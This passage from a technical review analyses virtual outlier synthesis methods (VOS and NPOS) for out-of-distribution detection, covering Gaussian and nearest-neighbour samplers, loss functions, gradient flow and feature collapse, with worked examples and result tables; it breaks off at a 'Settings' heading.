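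When a class's features have heavier tails than the fitted Gaussian, virtual outliers can be closer to the class mean than many real features are. Suppose that half of the features have 0.5 times the fitted spread in every direction and the rest have about 1.3 times the fitted spread. The average variance still matches the fitted Gaussian. In 1,024 dimensions, however, the first group lies about 16 units from the mean and the second about 42 units. The virtual outliers, which training labels as unknown, lie between the two groups at 34.7 units, closer to the mean than half of the class.

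The shared covariance can cause the same error for a whole class. If a class has 18% more variance than the shared matrix implies, its typical features are already as far out as its virtual outliers. In 128 dimensions the margin is wider, at about 55%. Müller and Hein measured how much class variances differ from the shared variance, as a squared relative difference averaged over random directions and over classes:

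| Model | Original features | Features scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A random direction in a space this large mixes all the axes, so the score mainly reflects differences in overall spread between classes, unless a few axes have extreme variances. Its square root then gives a typical difference of about 50% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT, a vision transformer trained with data augmentation and regularisation. A 50% difference is well above the 18% margin, so many classes would have typical features beyond their own outliers, while tighter classes would have outliers much farther out than intended. Both models are ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, and the differences could be smaller in a detector with 10 or 20.

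Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis detector by scaling each feature to length one before fitting the Gaussians, which removed the variation in length. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without this scaling, the detector accepted OOD images whose features were short, including plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly. Only three models did not improve, and two of them were augreg transformers whose feature lengths were already roughly what would be expected under a Gaussian.

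VOS fits its Gaussians to unscaled features, so variation in their length affects it directly. It is uncertain whether scaling would help VOS as much. Scaled features lie on the surface of a sphere, but a Gaussian sample usually would not, so the sampler would have to project it back.

The features of a class may also not form a single cluster. If the features of buses seen from the front and from the side formed two separate clusters, their mean would lie between the two, where there might be no buses. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's UMAP plot, some classes looked round and others elongated, but UMAP distorts shapes, so the plot only weakly supports the measurements of variance.

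### Neural collapse

Long training makes classes more compact. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The features of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from their overall centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles between them, about 96° for ten classes. The researchers called this neural collapse.

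Partial collapse would reduce the number of VOS's virtual outliers that land in other classes. As the spread within classes shrinks, the Mahalanobis distance between class means grows, so fewer samples drawn from one class's Gaussian fall closer to another class.

The sampler would be useless if each class's features collapsed completely to their mean. The fitted Gaussian shrinks with the class, so the outliers would converge on the mean too. In the pytorch-ood code, all that would remain of the covariance is the 0.0001 added to each variance for numerical stability. In 128 dimensions, this would place the outliers about 0.14 from the mean. That constant would then determine the boundary between known and unknown, and the space between classes would contain no outliers.

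Real networks usually don't reach exact collapse. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest features typically vary less within each class than features from earlier layers, but they don't fully collapse. Kim and Yoon likewise describe perfect collapse as rare in practice, and their analysis allows features to stay within some distance of the class mean. Neither account implies that the remaining spread is Gaussian or the same for every class.

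Partial collapse could also lead VOS to place outliers among the features of ordinary test images. VOS fits its Gaussians to training features and places outliers just outside them. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and the features of unseen images from the same classes may be less tightly packed.

### Whether the sampler needs a good fit

The Mahalanobis detector relies on the same kind of Gaussians as VOS, so its performance is an indirect test of the fit. Du and colleagues included it in their comparison, with COCO as the OOD data:

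| Training data | Mahalanobis, FPR95 (%) | Energy without outliers, FPR95 (%) | VOS, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 96.46 | 56.89 | 47.53 |
| BDD-100k | 57.66 | 60.06 | 44.27 |

A score unrelated to the input would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the Mahalanobis detector was no better than chance at this threshold on PASCAL VOC. Its AUROC was 59.25% there and 84.92% on BDD-100k. This gap suggests that the Gaussian model fits the features much better on BDD-100k, but it doesn't prove a poor fit on PASCAL VOC, because OOD objects may simply overlap with the ID features. Du and colleagues also ran the detector without its usual input perturbation, which they could not apply because cropping regions from the image interrupts the gradient.

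Janiak and colleagues found similar variation among image classifiers. Two properties of the ID features together predicted the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95: the number of directions in which nearby features spread, and how quickly the variance within classes declines from the widest axis to the narrowest. They also tried to correct the Gaussian fit by scaling feature lengths by different amounts, but the best amount depended on the model and the OOD data.

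The best argument for the Gaussian sampler is that VOS still improved on energy alone by more than nine points on PASCAL VOC, where the Mahalanobis detector failed. A detector has to rank every test input correctly, whereas a sampler only has to produce points that are, on the whole, less like familiar data than the real features are. The uncertainty head learns from the real features as well as the outliers, and can tolerate some misplaced outliers.

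The same result may also mean that the benefit depends little on the Gaussian fit. In Du and colleagues' tests, random Gaussian noise used as outliers gave an AUROC of 85.98%, compared with 88.70% for VOS.

Placing virtual outliers more carefully does not always improve detection. Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, GCOS, places them by moving outwards from the class means along directions in which the features vary little. On PASCAL VOC, its FPR95 was 51.28% with COCO and 60.69% with OpenImages, worse than the 47.53% and 51.33% for VOS.

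The Gaussian sampler has also made detection worse in some cases. Karzanov and Detyniecki trained classifiers on photographs of intact industrial objects from the MVTec dataset and tested them on defective ones. The FPR95 was 27.69% without outliers and 70.77% with VOS. These equal 18/65 and 46/65, which suggests that the comparison used only 65 defective objects, but a gap of 28 objects is still large. The small training set of 1,319 images does not explain the gap on its own, because VOS lowered FPR95 from 80% to 5% on a dog-breed dataset of about the same size. One possible reason is that a scratched bottle differs from an intact one only in small details, so its features may lie well inside the shell of outliers that the Gaussian sampler places around all bottles.

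Kumar and colleagues tested whether outliers should lie exactly at the edge of the data. Using a more flexible density model, they moved outliers step by step until their average likelihood matched that of the least likely ID feature. These outliers worked less well than those found by drawing random candidates and keeping the least likely one. They suggest that outliers confined to the edge do not represent the wider region beyond it. If that is right, sampling from a thin shell is a weakness of VOS even where the Gaussian fits well.

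## How sampled outliers change the network during training

Virtual outliers affect the network through a loss that compares them with real features. VOS reduces each feature vector to a single number, its energy, and compares the energies, while NPOS passes the whole vector to a small classifier. This difference determines which of the network's weights the outliers can change and how much their position in feature space matters.

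### The VOS loss

At each step, the current batch supplies ID features and the sampler supplies outliers. VOS passes both through the final linear layer to get logits fₖ, then computes an energy for each. In the object detector, the energy has a learned weight wₖ for every class:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(fₖ)

Setting every weight wₖ to 1 gives the ordinary energy. Because wₖ exp(fₖ) equals exp(fₖ + log wₖ), each weight shifts its class's logit in the energy without affecting the classification. Du and colleagues added the weights because some classes have far more training objects than others, and on BDD-100k the learned weights roughly followed those counts.

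The uncertainty head φ turns the energy into a number that should be positive for outliers and negative for ID features. The loss is

L_unc = mean of log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) over outliers v + mean of log(1 + exp(φ(E(x)))) over ID inputs x

and the network minimises L_task + 0.1 × L_unc. For an image classifier, L_task is the usual cross-entropy. For a detector it also includes the error in the predicted boxes. At test time, the score is the head's probability that the input is familiar, 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))).

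Du and colleagues derive this from a simpler loss that counts errors, with ID data meant to have negative energy and outliers positive energy. The formula they print has its inequalities reversed. It penalises outliers with E > 0 and ID inputs with E ≤ 0, so minimising it would produce the opposite of what the text describes. The logistic version agrees with both the text and the test score. It also moves the boundary from E = 0 to φ(E) = 0, which the head can place at any energy. (Karzanov and Detyniecki write the same loss with the sign of φ flipped, which is harmless if the score is flipped too.)

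The energy is convenient to train because the class probabilities don't fully determine it. Adding the same vector c to every class's weight vector lowers the energy by c·z without changing the class probabilities. The final layer can therefore separate outliers from ID features along one direction without losing accuracy.

### A worked example

In this example, the features are two-dimensional and the three classes have weight vectors (2, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 3). Every wₖ is 1, and the head is φ(E) = E + 4.

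| | Feature | Logits | Energy | φ | Probability of being familiar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID feature | (3, 1) | 5, 1, 0 | −5.02 | −1.02 | 74% | 0.31 |
| Outlier | (1, 0) | 2, 0, −1 | −2.17 | 1.83 | 14% | 0.15 |

The two losses add up to 0.46 and contribute 0.046 to the total after weighting. If the ID feature belongs to the first class, its classification loss is only 0.025. Both energies are negative, so a fixed boundary at zero would misclassify the outlier, but the head's boundary at −4 separates it from the ID feature.

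### What the energy cannot separate

A second outlier at (5, 2) is the same distance from (3, 1) as the first but on the opposite side. Its logits are 8, 2 and 1 and its energy is −8.00, so the head gives it a 98% probability of being familiar and its loss is 4.02. If (3, 1) is the class mean, the Gaussian sampler is equally likely to draw either outlier. Their average energy is −5.09, slightly lower than the energy at the mean.

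No choice of final-layer weights can reverse this, because of the convexity noted earlier. The low-energy region also extends without limit along each class's weight vector. So if φ always increases with energy, VOS cannot enclose a class in feature space, although a closed boundary was one of Tax and Duin's conditions for training on artificial outliers.

The pytorch-ood documentation suggests such a head, a single linear layer. Once trained to give outliers higher values, it ranks test inputs in the same order as the class-weighted energy. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so any improvement in them must come from changes in the logits and class weights. Du and colleagues' detector uses a two-layer head with 512 hidden units, which could also learn to flag unusually low energies, but it still gives any two features with the same energy the same score.

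As noted earlier, VOS probably learns mostly from differences between real features and the fitted Gaussians. Some of these differences may arise because the sampler fits its Gaussians to a queue that includes older features, while the ID energies come from the current batch. If training steadily lowers the energy of ID features, outliers based on the queue will have higher energies simply because they are out of date. Du and colleagues' experiments don't measure this effect.

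The energy also ignores the final layer's null space, the set of directions that change no logit. For a classifier with 128-dimensional features and ten classes, the null space has at least 118 dimensions. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, call these directions blind spots and propose two remedies. The first is an extra linear layer that shrinks the features before the sampler and the final layer use them. The second is a penalty that discourages the final layer from responding very weakly in any of the remaining directions. They retrained VOS on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting:

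| Feature size | Penalty | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | No | 33.66 | 92.15 | 94.83 |
| 128 | Yes | 33.19 | 92.92 | 94.66 |
| 96 | Yes | 28.22 | 94.78 | 94.74 |
| 10 | No | 37.61 | 92.71 | 91.95 |

The combination in the third row helped, but probably not for the reason Isaac-Medina and colleagues give. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the network still reduces the original 128 dimensions to ten logits and ignores at least 118 directions. The extra layer discards some of those directions earlier. VOS therefore draws outliers in a smaller space, where a larger share of each outlier's displacement affects the logits. Shrinking the features to ten dimensions, which can remove the final layer's null space, raised FPR95 above the original figure. They also tried several penalty strengths and report the best, which favours the modified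 versions.

### Alternative losses and the weight

Du and colleagues kept the Gaussian sampler and varied the loss. The hinge loss, from the 2020 paper on energy-based detection, penalises ID energies above one fixed margin and outlier energies below another. The extra-class version drops the head and trains the classifier to label outliers as one more class. COCO supplied the OOD data:

| Loss | FPR95, PASCAL VOC | AUROC | mAP | FPR95, BDD-100k | AUROC | mAP |
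|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, learned class weights | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |
| Logistic, equal class weights | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 |
| Hinge | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 |

On PASCAL VOC, the logistic and hinge losses differ by 2.2 points in FPR95, which is less than the 2.9-point standard deviation between runs of VOS. The hinge loss was clearly worse at labelling known objects on that dataset, and its FPR95 on BDD-100k was ten points higher. Learned class weights lowered FPR95 by four or five points but barely changed AUROC on PASCAL VOC. The extra class was by far the worst option on PASCAL VOC but slightly better than the hinge loss on BDD-100k. Du and colleagues explain that an additional class makes object classification harder, and the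 lower mAP on both datasets supports this.

Karzanov and Detyniecki also drop the head, but they compare energies in pairs, one outlier with one ID feature. The loss is zero when the outlier's energy is higher by at least a margin, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. They set the margin to the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of the ID scores in the batch, so it adapts as the energies change. At test time they score inputs by energy alone.

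Du and colleagues describe the logistic loss as free of hyperparameters, but its weight in the total still has to be chosen. They tested several weights on PASCAL VOC, with the speckled validation images as OOD data:

| Weight | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.20 | 82.64 | 48.8 |
| 0.1 | 54.69 | 83.41 | 48.7 |
| 0.15 | 59.32 | 77.47 | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 99.33 | 57.46 | 36.4 |

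At a weight of 0.5, the detector lost a quarter of its mAP and accepted nearly every corrupted object. This may have happened because the outliers are so close to the ID features that lowering their logits also lowers those of real objects nearby. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered AUROC by six points, while cutting it to a tenth of its value lowered AUROC by less than one.

### The NPOS loss and test score

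Tao and colleagues give the head the feature vector itself. Their φ is a two-layer network with 16 hidden units, and here positive values mean familiar:

L_unc = mean of log(1 + exp(φ(v))) over outliers v + mean of log(1 + exp(−φ(z))) over ID features z

The weight is again 0.1. This head can use directions that don't affect the logits, and it can in principle form a closed boundary around the ID features, which an energy threshold cannot do.

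NPOS does not use that boundary at test time, however. It discards the head and compares the feature with a prototype for each class, a vector that represents the class and towards which the classification loss pulls its features. If cⱼ is the cosine similarity between the feature and prototype j, the score is

S = maxⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. With τ = 0.1, a value Tao and colleagues use when training from scratch, similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 99.9%, and similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 67%.

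Cosine similarity ignores length, so the score cannot grow simply because a feature is longer. Like ordinary softmax confidence, though, it has the weakness of depending only on the differences between similarities. Similarities of 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2 therefore also give 99.9%, even though the feature is much farther from its nearest prototype than in the first case.

The outliers can therefore improve the NPOS score only indirectly. They train the head, and the gradient of the head's loss passes through the ID features to update the encoder (all the layers that produce the features). Tao and colleagues' test of the loss weight suggests that this improves detection. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a weight of 0.01 gave results close to those without outliers, and 0.1 gave a much lower FPR95. Larger weights eventually made detection worse.

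### Where the gradients go

In the pytorch-ood version of VOS, the sampler uses stored features, which pass no gradient back to the encoder. The outlier part of the loss can therefore update only the final layer, the class weights and the head. The in-distribution part updates these and the encoder, because the current batch's logits are still connected to the encoder.

For a single ID feature z, the gradient of its loss is

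∂L/∂z = −σ(φ(E)) φ′(E) Σₖ pₖ aₖ

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), φ′ is the slope of the head, aₖ is the weight vector of class k and pₖ is that class's share of the sum inside the energy. If φ rises with energy, a training step pushes the feature along a weighted average of the class vectors, which is mostly the vector of the most likely class. The outliers' positions don't appear in this formula. They affect the size of the push through the head, and its direction only gradually, as they alter the final layer.

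In the worked example, the uncertainty loss raises the ID feature's top logit with a gradient of 0.026 after weighting, and the cross-entropy adds 0.024. With a weight of 0.1, the uncertainty loss can therefore be as influential as the classification loss for an object that the network already classifies well. Part of the benefit of VOS may come from this general pressure to give familiar images larger logits. Some outliers are necessary, because without them the head could classify every input as familiar and the pressure would disappear, but their exact location may not matter.

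In NPOS, the corresponding gradient is −σ(−φ(z)) ∇φ(z). Its direction depends on the slope of φ at z, which the outliers shape directly. Outliers on one side of a class can push its features towards the other side, so placement affects the encoder more directly than in VOS. Tao and colleagues' equations do not show whether gradients also pass through an outlier to the ID feature it was sampled around, but their queues follow those of VOS, which suggests that the gradients do not.

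The encoder processes only familiar images during training, because a virtual outlier is sampled in feature space and has no image behind it. The loss therefore never corrects the feature that the encoder produces for an unfamiliar image. If the training classes are animals and vehicles, the way the encoder handles a teapot changes only as a side effect of what it learns about those classes. Outlier exposure avoids this limitation because its outliers are real images. *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) also avoids it, by altering training images to destroy the features that identify their class and using the results as outliers.

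### Feature collapse

The indirect training matters most when the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to the same feature as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls this feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, described earlier, in which the features of a single known class shrink together. A sampler or head cannot separate two images that have the same feature, so training must also change the encoder.

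Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate feature collapse with two classes that form separate clusters in the plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region ended up among the features of one class. Training did not require the network to preserve the second dimension, because position along the line was enough to tell the classes apart. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows on another two-dimensional task that test accuracy does not reveal collapse, since networks with and without it classified equally well.

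On real images, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of model that apply a Gaussian process, a distance-based predictor, to a network's features. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, they compared ordinary encoders with encoders constrained to preserve distances:

| Model | AUROC, unconstrained (%) | AUROC, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 49.8 | 95.9 |
| GPDNN | 87.6 | 95.8 |

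With the constraint, the first model's score rose from chance level to near the maximum, even though the unconstrained version classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. However, the unconstrained encoders were VGG-19 networks and the constrained ones were wide ResNets, so the architecture changed along with the constraint. There is also a proof that the training objective encourages collapse, but it relies on a term specific to Gaussian processes that is absent from the losses of VOS and NPOS.

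In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained softmax classifiers on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and used images of clothing as OOD data. In two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, the clothing had about the same estimated feature density as the digits. In a ResNet-18 with a distance constraint, the densities did not overlap. Collapse would produce the overlap seen in the older networks, but similar densities do not prove that the features coincide, because a poorly fitted Gaussian can assign the same density to points that are far apart. The architecture again changed together with the constraint, so the difference cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

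### Remedies for collapse

The main remedy is to require that different images have different features. A bi-Lipschitz constraint does this by bounding distances on both sides:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here h is the encoder, d is a distance between images, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in an image from causing large changes in its feature.

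One way to approximate this is to combine residual connections, in which a layer adds its output to its input, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Suppose a layer computes x + g(x), where g multiplies distances by at most q, and q is less than 1. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their outputs are at least (1 − q)D apart, because g can cancel at most qD of the difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that this method is more stable than penalising the network's gradients directly and needs far fewer computing resources than reversible networks.

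The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With q = 0.5, twelve such layers preserve only 1/4,096 of the original distance in the worst case. Also, no continuous function can map a full region of a high-dimensional space into fewer dimensions without sending some different points to the same place, so an encoder that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible images. At best, it can satisfy it for a smaller set, such as natural photographs.

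In practice, the approach has still given good results. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class after training a constrained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, without using any outliers. The comparison shows average AUROC over 25 runs:

| OOD data | Energy, ordinary network (%) | Gaussian density, constrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.56 | 97.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.89 | 91.34 |
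| Tiny ImageNet | 88.11 | 91.07 |

Both the score and the encoder differ between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much the constraint alone contributed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) examined the constraint more directly and found that it reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The ResNet-based networks that Du and colleagues used for VOS have these connections, so their features may collapse less than the VGG examples suggest. The 2023 paper also tested an additional loss that penalizes errors in reconstructing the image from its features. This loss did not prevent collapse, and features irrelevant to the classes could still disappear completely.

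*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that stronger smoothness constraints are not always better, because a smaller upper constant concentrates features around their mean and so increases collapse. This holds for absolute distances, but halving every feature would halve the constant without making any two images harder to tell apart. A stronger constraint does harm if it shrinks the gap between familiar and unfamiliar features more than it shrinks the spread of the familiar ones.

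A deeper problem is that the constraint requires a fixed distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images, as *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, while replacing the dog's head with an unfamiliar breed's may change only a small part of the image. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would place the two copies of the same dog farther apart than the two breeds.

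## Sampling around boundary points found by nearest neighbours

NPOS makes virtual outliers by adding random noise to stored features that have few other features nearby. Because the method relies on distances between features, NPOS also changes the classification loss so that each class's features cluster around a single direction.

### The nearest-neighbour detector

VOS took its Gaussians from the Mahalanobis detector, and NPOS likewise took its density measure from an earlier detector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the features of the training images and score a test image by its k-NN distance, the distance from its feature to the k-th nearest stored one. They turned to neighbours after a normality test rejected a Gaussian fit for every class. Before measuring distances, they scale each feature to length one:

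z = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where h is the encoder and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored feature.

The link to density comes from counting. A ball of radius rₖ around z contains k of the n stored features, so dividing k/n by the size of the ball gives an estimate of the density at z. Features of length one with d coordinates lie on a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so the estimate is

p̂(z) = k / (n · c · rₖ^(d−1))

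where c is a constant. In many dimensions this number is extremely sensitive. With the 512-dimensional features of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a distance 1% larger means an estimated density about 160 times lower. The detector needs only the ranking, however, and a larger distance always means a lower estimate. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the distance gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on this estimate, if OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low.

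Scaling lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05 points. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so without scaling, the features of two ID images can be far apart simply because both are long.

Sun and colleagues compared the two detectors on networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. The figures are averages over several OOD datasets:

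| Training data | Loss | Mahalanobis, FPR95 (%) | k-NN, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 16.52 | 11.07 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 63.24 | 38.47 |

The k-NN detector has the better average in every row, but in the first row the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five OOD datasets. It lost on average because it failed badly on the other two. The training loss mattered about as much as the choice of detector.

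The best k depends on n, the number of features the detector stores. It was 1,000 with all of ImageNet and 10 with a random 1% of the features, which gave almost the same FPR95 (39.18%). This fits the formula, in which k and n appear only as a ratio.

### Features on a sphere

Scaled features lie on the surface of a sphere, hence the name hyperspherical embedding. The usual model for a class on a sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian:

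p(z | class j) = Z · exp(κ μⱼᵀz)

Here μⱼ is the class prototype, a unit vector, κ sets how tightly the class clusters around it, and Z is a normalising constant. If all classes are equally common and share one κ, Bayes' rule gives each class a probability proportional to exp(μⱼᵀz/τ), with τ = 1/κ. The NPOS test score uses this softmax. The NPOS sampler assumes no shape for the classes, but the classifier it works with suits round clusters of equal width.

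That model gives each class a single centre, which *MARVEL* (2026) identifies as a limitation. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) instead gives each class several prototypes and adjusts their number during training, because simple classes need fewer than complex ones. The single-prototype version is still used, for example in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

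A network can also learn to arrange its classes on the sphere in a way that helps detection. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced CIDER, a training method with two losses. A compactness loss, which is cross-entropy on the softmax above, pulls each feature towards its class prototype. A dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. They measured the resulting angles on CIFAR-10, along with a separability score for how much farther OOD features lie from their nearest prototype than ID features do:

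| Training loss | Between prototypes | Feature to own prototype | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The classes became only about three degrees tighter, while the angle between prototypes grew by twenty degrees and separability more than tripled. Distance between classes may therefore matter more than tightness within them, and NPOS has no dispersion loss to increase that distance.

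Ming and colleagues also tested both detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-100. With contrastive features, the k-NN detector had a lower FPR95 than the Mahalanobis detector, 60.22% against 67.16%. With CIDER features, the Mahalanobis detector had the lower FPR95, 44.39% against 46.89%. Once training has arranged the classes well, a Gaussian may describe them as well as nearest-neighbour distances do, which weakens the case for a non-parametric sampler on such features.

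### The prototype loss

The classification loss uses the same cosine similarities as the test score, written fⱼ here for class j. For an image of class y, it is

L_task = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / (τ‖f‖)) ]

In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The prototypes are CLIP's embeddings of a short text for each class name. They stay fixed while training adjusts the last two blocks of the image encoder. A network trained from scratch has no text embeddings, so each prototype is a running average of its class's features:

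μⱼ ← normalise(0.95 μⱼ + 0.05 z)

After 14 new features from the class, the old prototype contributes slightly less than half of the average.

The loss divides by ‖f‖. If ‖f‖ is the length of the vector of similarities, as the notation suggests, halving every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. Similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.45, 0.1 and 0.05, even though the second feature is much farther from its prototype. So a feature can move in any direction at right angles to all the prototypes without changing the loss. With 100 classes and 512 dimensions, there are at least 412 independent directions of this kind, so the printed loss does not by itself force a class into a tight cluster.

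The best temperature reported for the CLIP model is also puzzling. It is τ = 8, compared with 0.1 for networks trained from scratch. If τ really were 8, the softmax would be almost flat, and with 100 classes the lowest possible loss would be about 4.48, barely below the 4.61 of a uniform guess. The reported value is probably 1/τ, since 1/8 is close to 0.1.

Replacing this loss with ordinary cross-entropy, while still training with outliers, raised FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 5.76% to 17.94%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the sampler benefits from compact features. But they kept everything else the same, presumably including the cosine-based test score. Ordinary cross-entropy does not train features for that score, so the mismatch may account for some of the 12-point gap.

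### The sampler on a circle

At each training step that uses outliers, the NPOS sampler does the following:

1. It adds the current batch's features to a queue for each class, as VOS does.
2. It scales the stored features to length one, computes each one's k-NN distance within its own class, and selects the m features with the largest distances as boundary samples.
3. Around each boundary sample, it draws p candidates from a round Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction.
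4. From each group of p candidates, it keeps the one with the largest k-NN distance to the stored features.

The outliers then go to the uncertainty head along with the ID features.

Take a class with six stored features on a circle, with k = 2 and m = 2:

| Feature | Angle | Second-nearest neighbour | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 20° away | 0.35 |
| B | 10° | 10° away | 0.17 |
| C | 20° | 10° away | 0.17 |
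| D | 30° | 15° away | 0.26 |
| E | 45° | 25° away | 0.43 |
| F | 80° | 50° away | 0.85 |

The boundary samples are E and F. Feature A is at one end of the class, but the sampler doesn't select it because B and C are close by. It does select E, even though E has familiar features on both sides. A boundary sample is therefore a feature in a sparse area, which is not always the edge of the class.

Now let p = 3, and for simplicity add the same three random displacements to both boundary samples:

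| Displacement | Candidate near E | k-NN distance | Candidate near F | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0.1) | (0.41, 0.81) | 0.32 | (−0.13, 1.08) | 0.92 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.91, 0.51) | 0.17 | (0.37, 0.78) | 0.34 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.81, 1.01) | 0.51 | (0.27, 1.28) | 0.72 |

The sampler keeps (0.81, 1.01) and (−0.13, 1.08). Both are outside the circle, because a round Gaussian spreads in every direction and nothing in the paper's equations scales the candidates back to length one. (Those equations also centre the Gaussian on the unscaled feature, although they measure k-NN distances between scaled ones. The example uses scaled features throughout.)

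*OVOR* (Huang, Chen and Hsu, 2024) adapts NPOS to class-incremental learning, in which a model learns its classes in successive groups. It ranks all the candidates in a single pool, whereas the original NPOS guarantees one outlier for every boundary sample. In the example, keeping two outliers from the pool would select the candidates at distances 0.92 and 0.72, both near F. Pooling therefore concentrates outliers around the most isolated features.

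NPOS builds its outliers around isolated training features, which are not always a good guide to where the familiar region ends because some may come from odd or mislabelled images. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such extreme features harm detectors that rely on distance, and moves the features towards the centre before scoring.

### Rejection sampling and the practical algorithm

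Tao and colleagues derive their sampler from rejection sampling, which draws from an easy distribution and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow a harder one. Their target is the ideal outlier distribution described earlier, the part of the estimated ID density p̂ below β. The derivation has three steps:

1. Pick one of the n training features at random, with equal probability.
2. Draw a candidate v from a round Gaussian centred on it.
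3. Accept v with probability Q(v) / (M · p̂(v)), where Q is the target density and M is an upper bound on Q/p̂.

Together, the first two steps draw from a kernel density estimate, the average of n small Gaussians:

p̂(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(v; h(xᵢ), σ²I)

Let Z_out be the probability mass of this distribution where p̂(v) < β. The target density is p̂(v)/Z_out in that region and zero elsewhere, so M = 1/Z_out is a valid bound. The acceptance probability is then 1 if p̂(v) < β and 0 otherwise, so the acceptance step needs no further randomness.

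If β leaves 5% of the distribution below it, this procedure accepts about one candidate in twenty. Tao and colleagues consider this too inefficient because most draws land in dense areas. But the practical algorithm draws 1,000 candidates for each outlier it keeps, fifty times as many, so its main effect is to change where the outliers lie.

The practical algorithm samples only around boundary points, so its candidates no longer follow p̂. It also replaces the kernel estimate with k-NN distance, which it measures within one class by default. An outlier can therefore be far from its own class but close to another, as can happen in VOS.

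The most important change is replacing the threshold with a ranking. In the circle example, a rule that accepted every candidate with a k-NN distance above 0.6 would keep two near F and none near E, while the ranking keeps one near each. The ranking returns an outlier even if all the candidates around a boundary sample are in a dense area, and Huang and colleagues note that some outliers do land among the training features. If all the candidates are in sparse areas, the ranking keeps only the one with the largest k-NN distance.

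The practical algorithm therefore does not use the level β, and its outliers do not follow the target distribution. The argument that the best classifier's boundary is a density contour relies on that distribution, so it motivates NPOS but does not guarantee that the trained head will learn such a boundary.

### Settings

For networks trained from scratch, Tao and colleagues used these settings:

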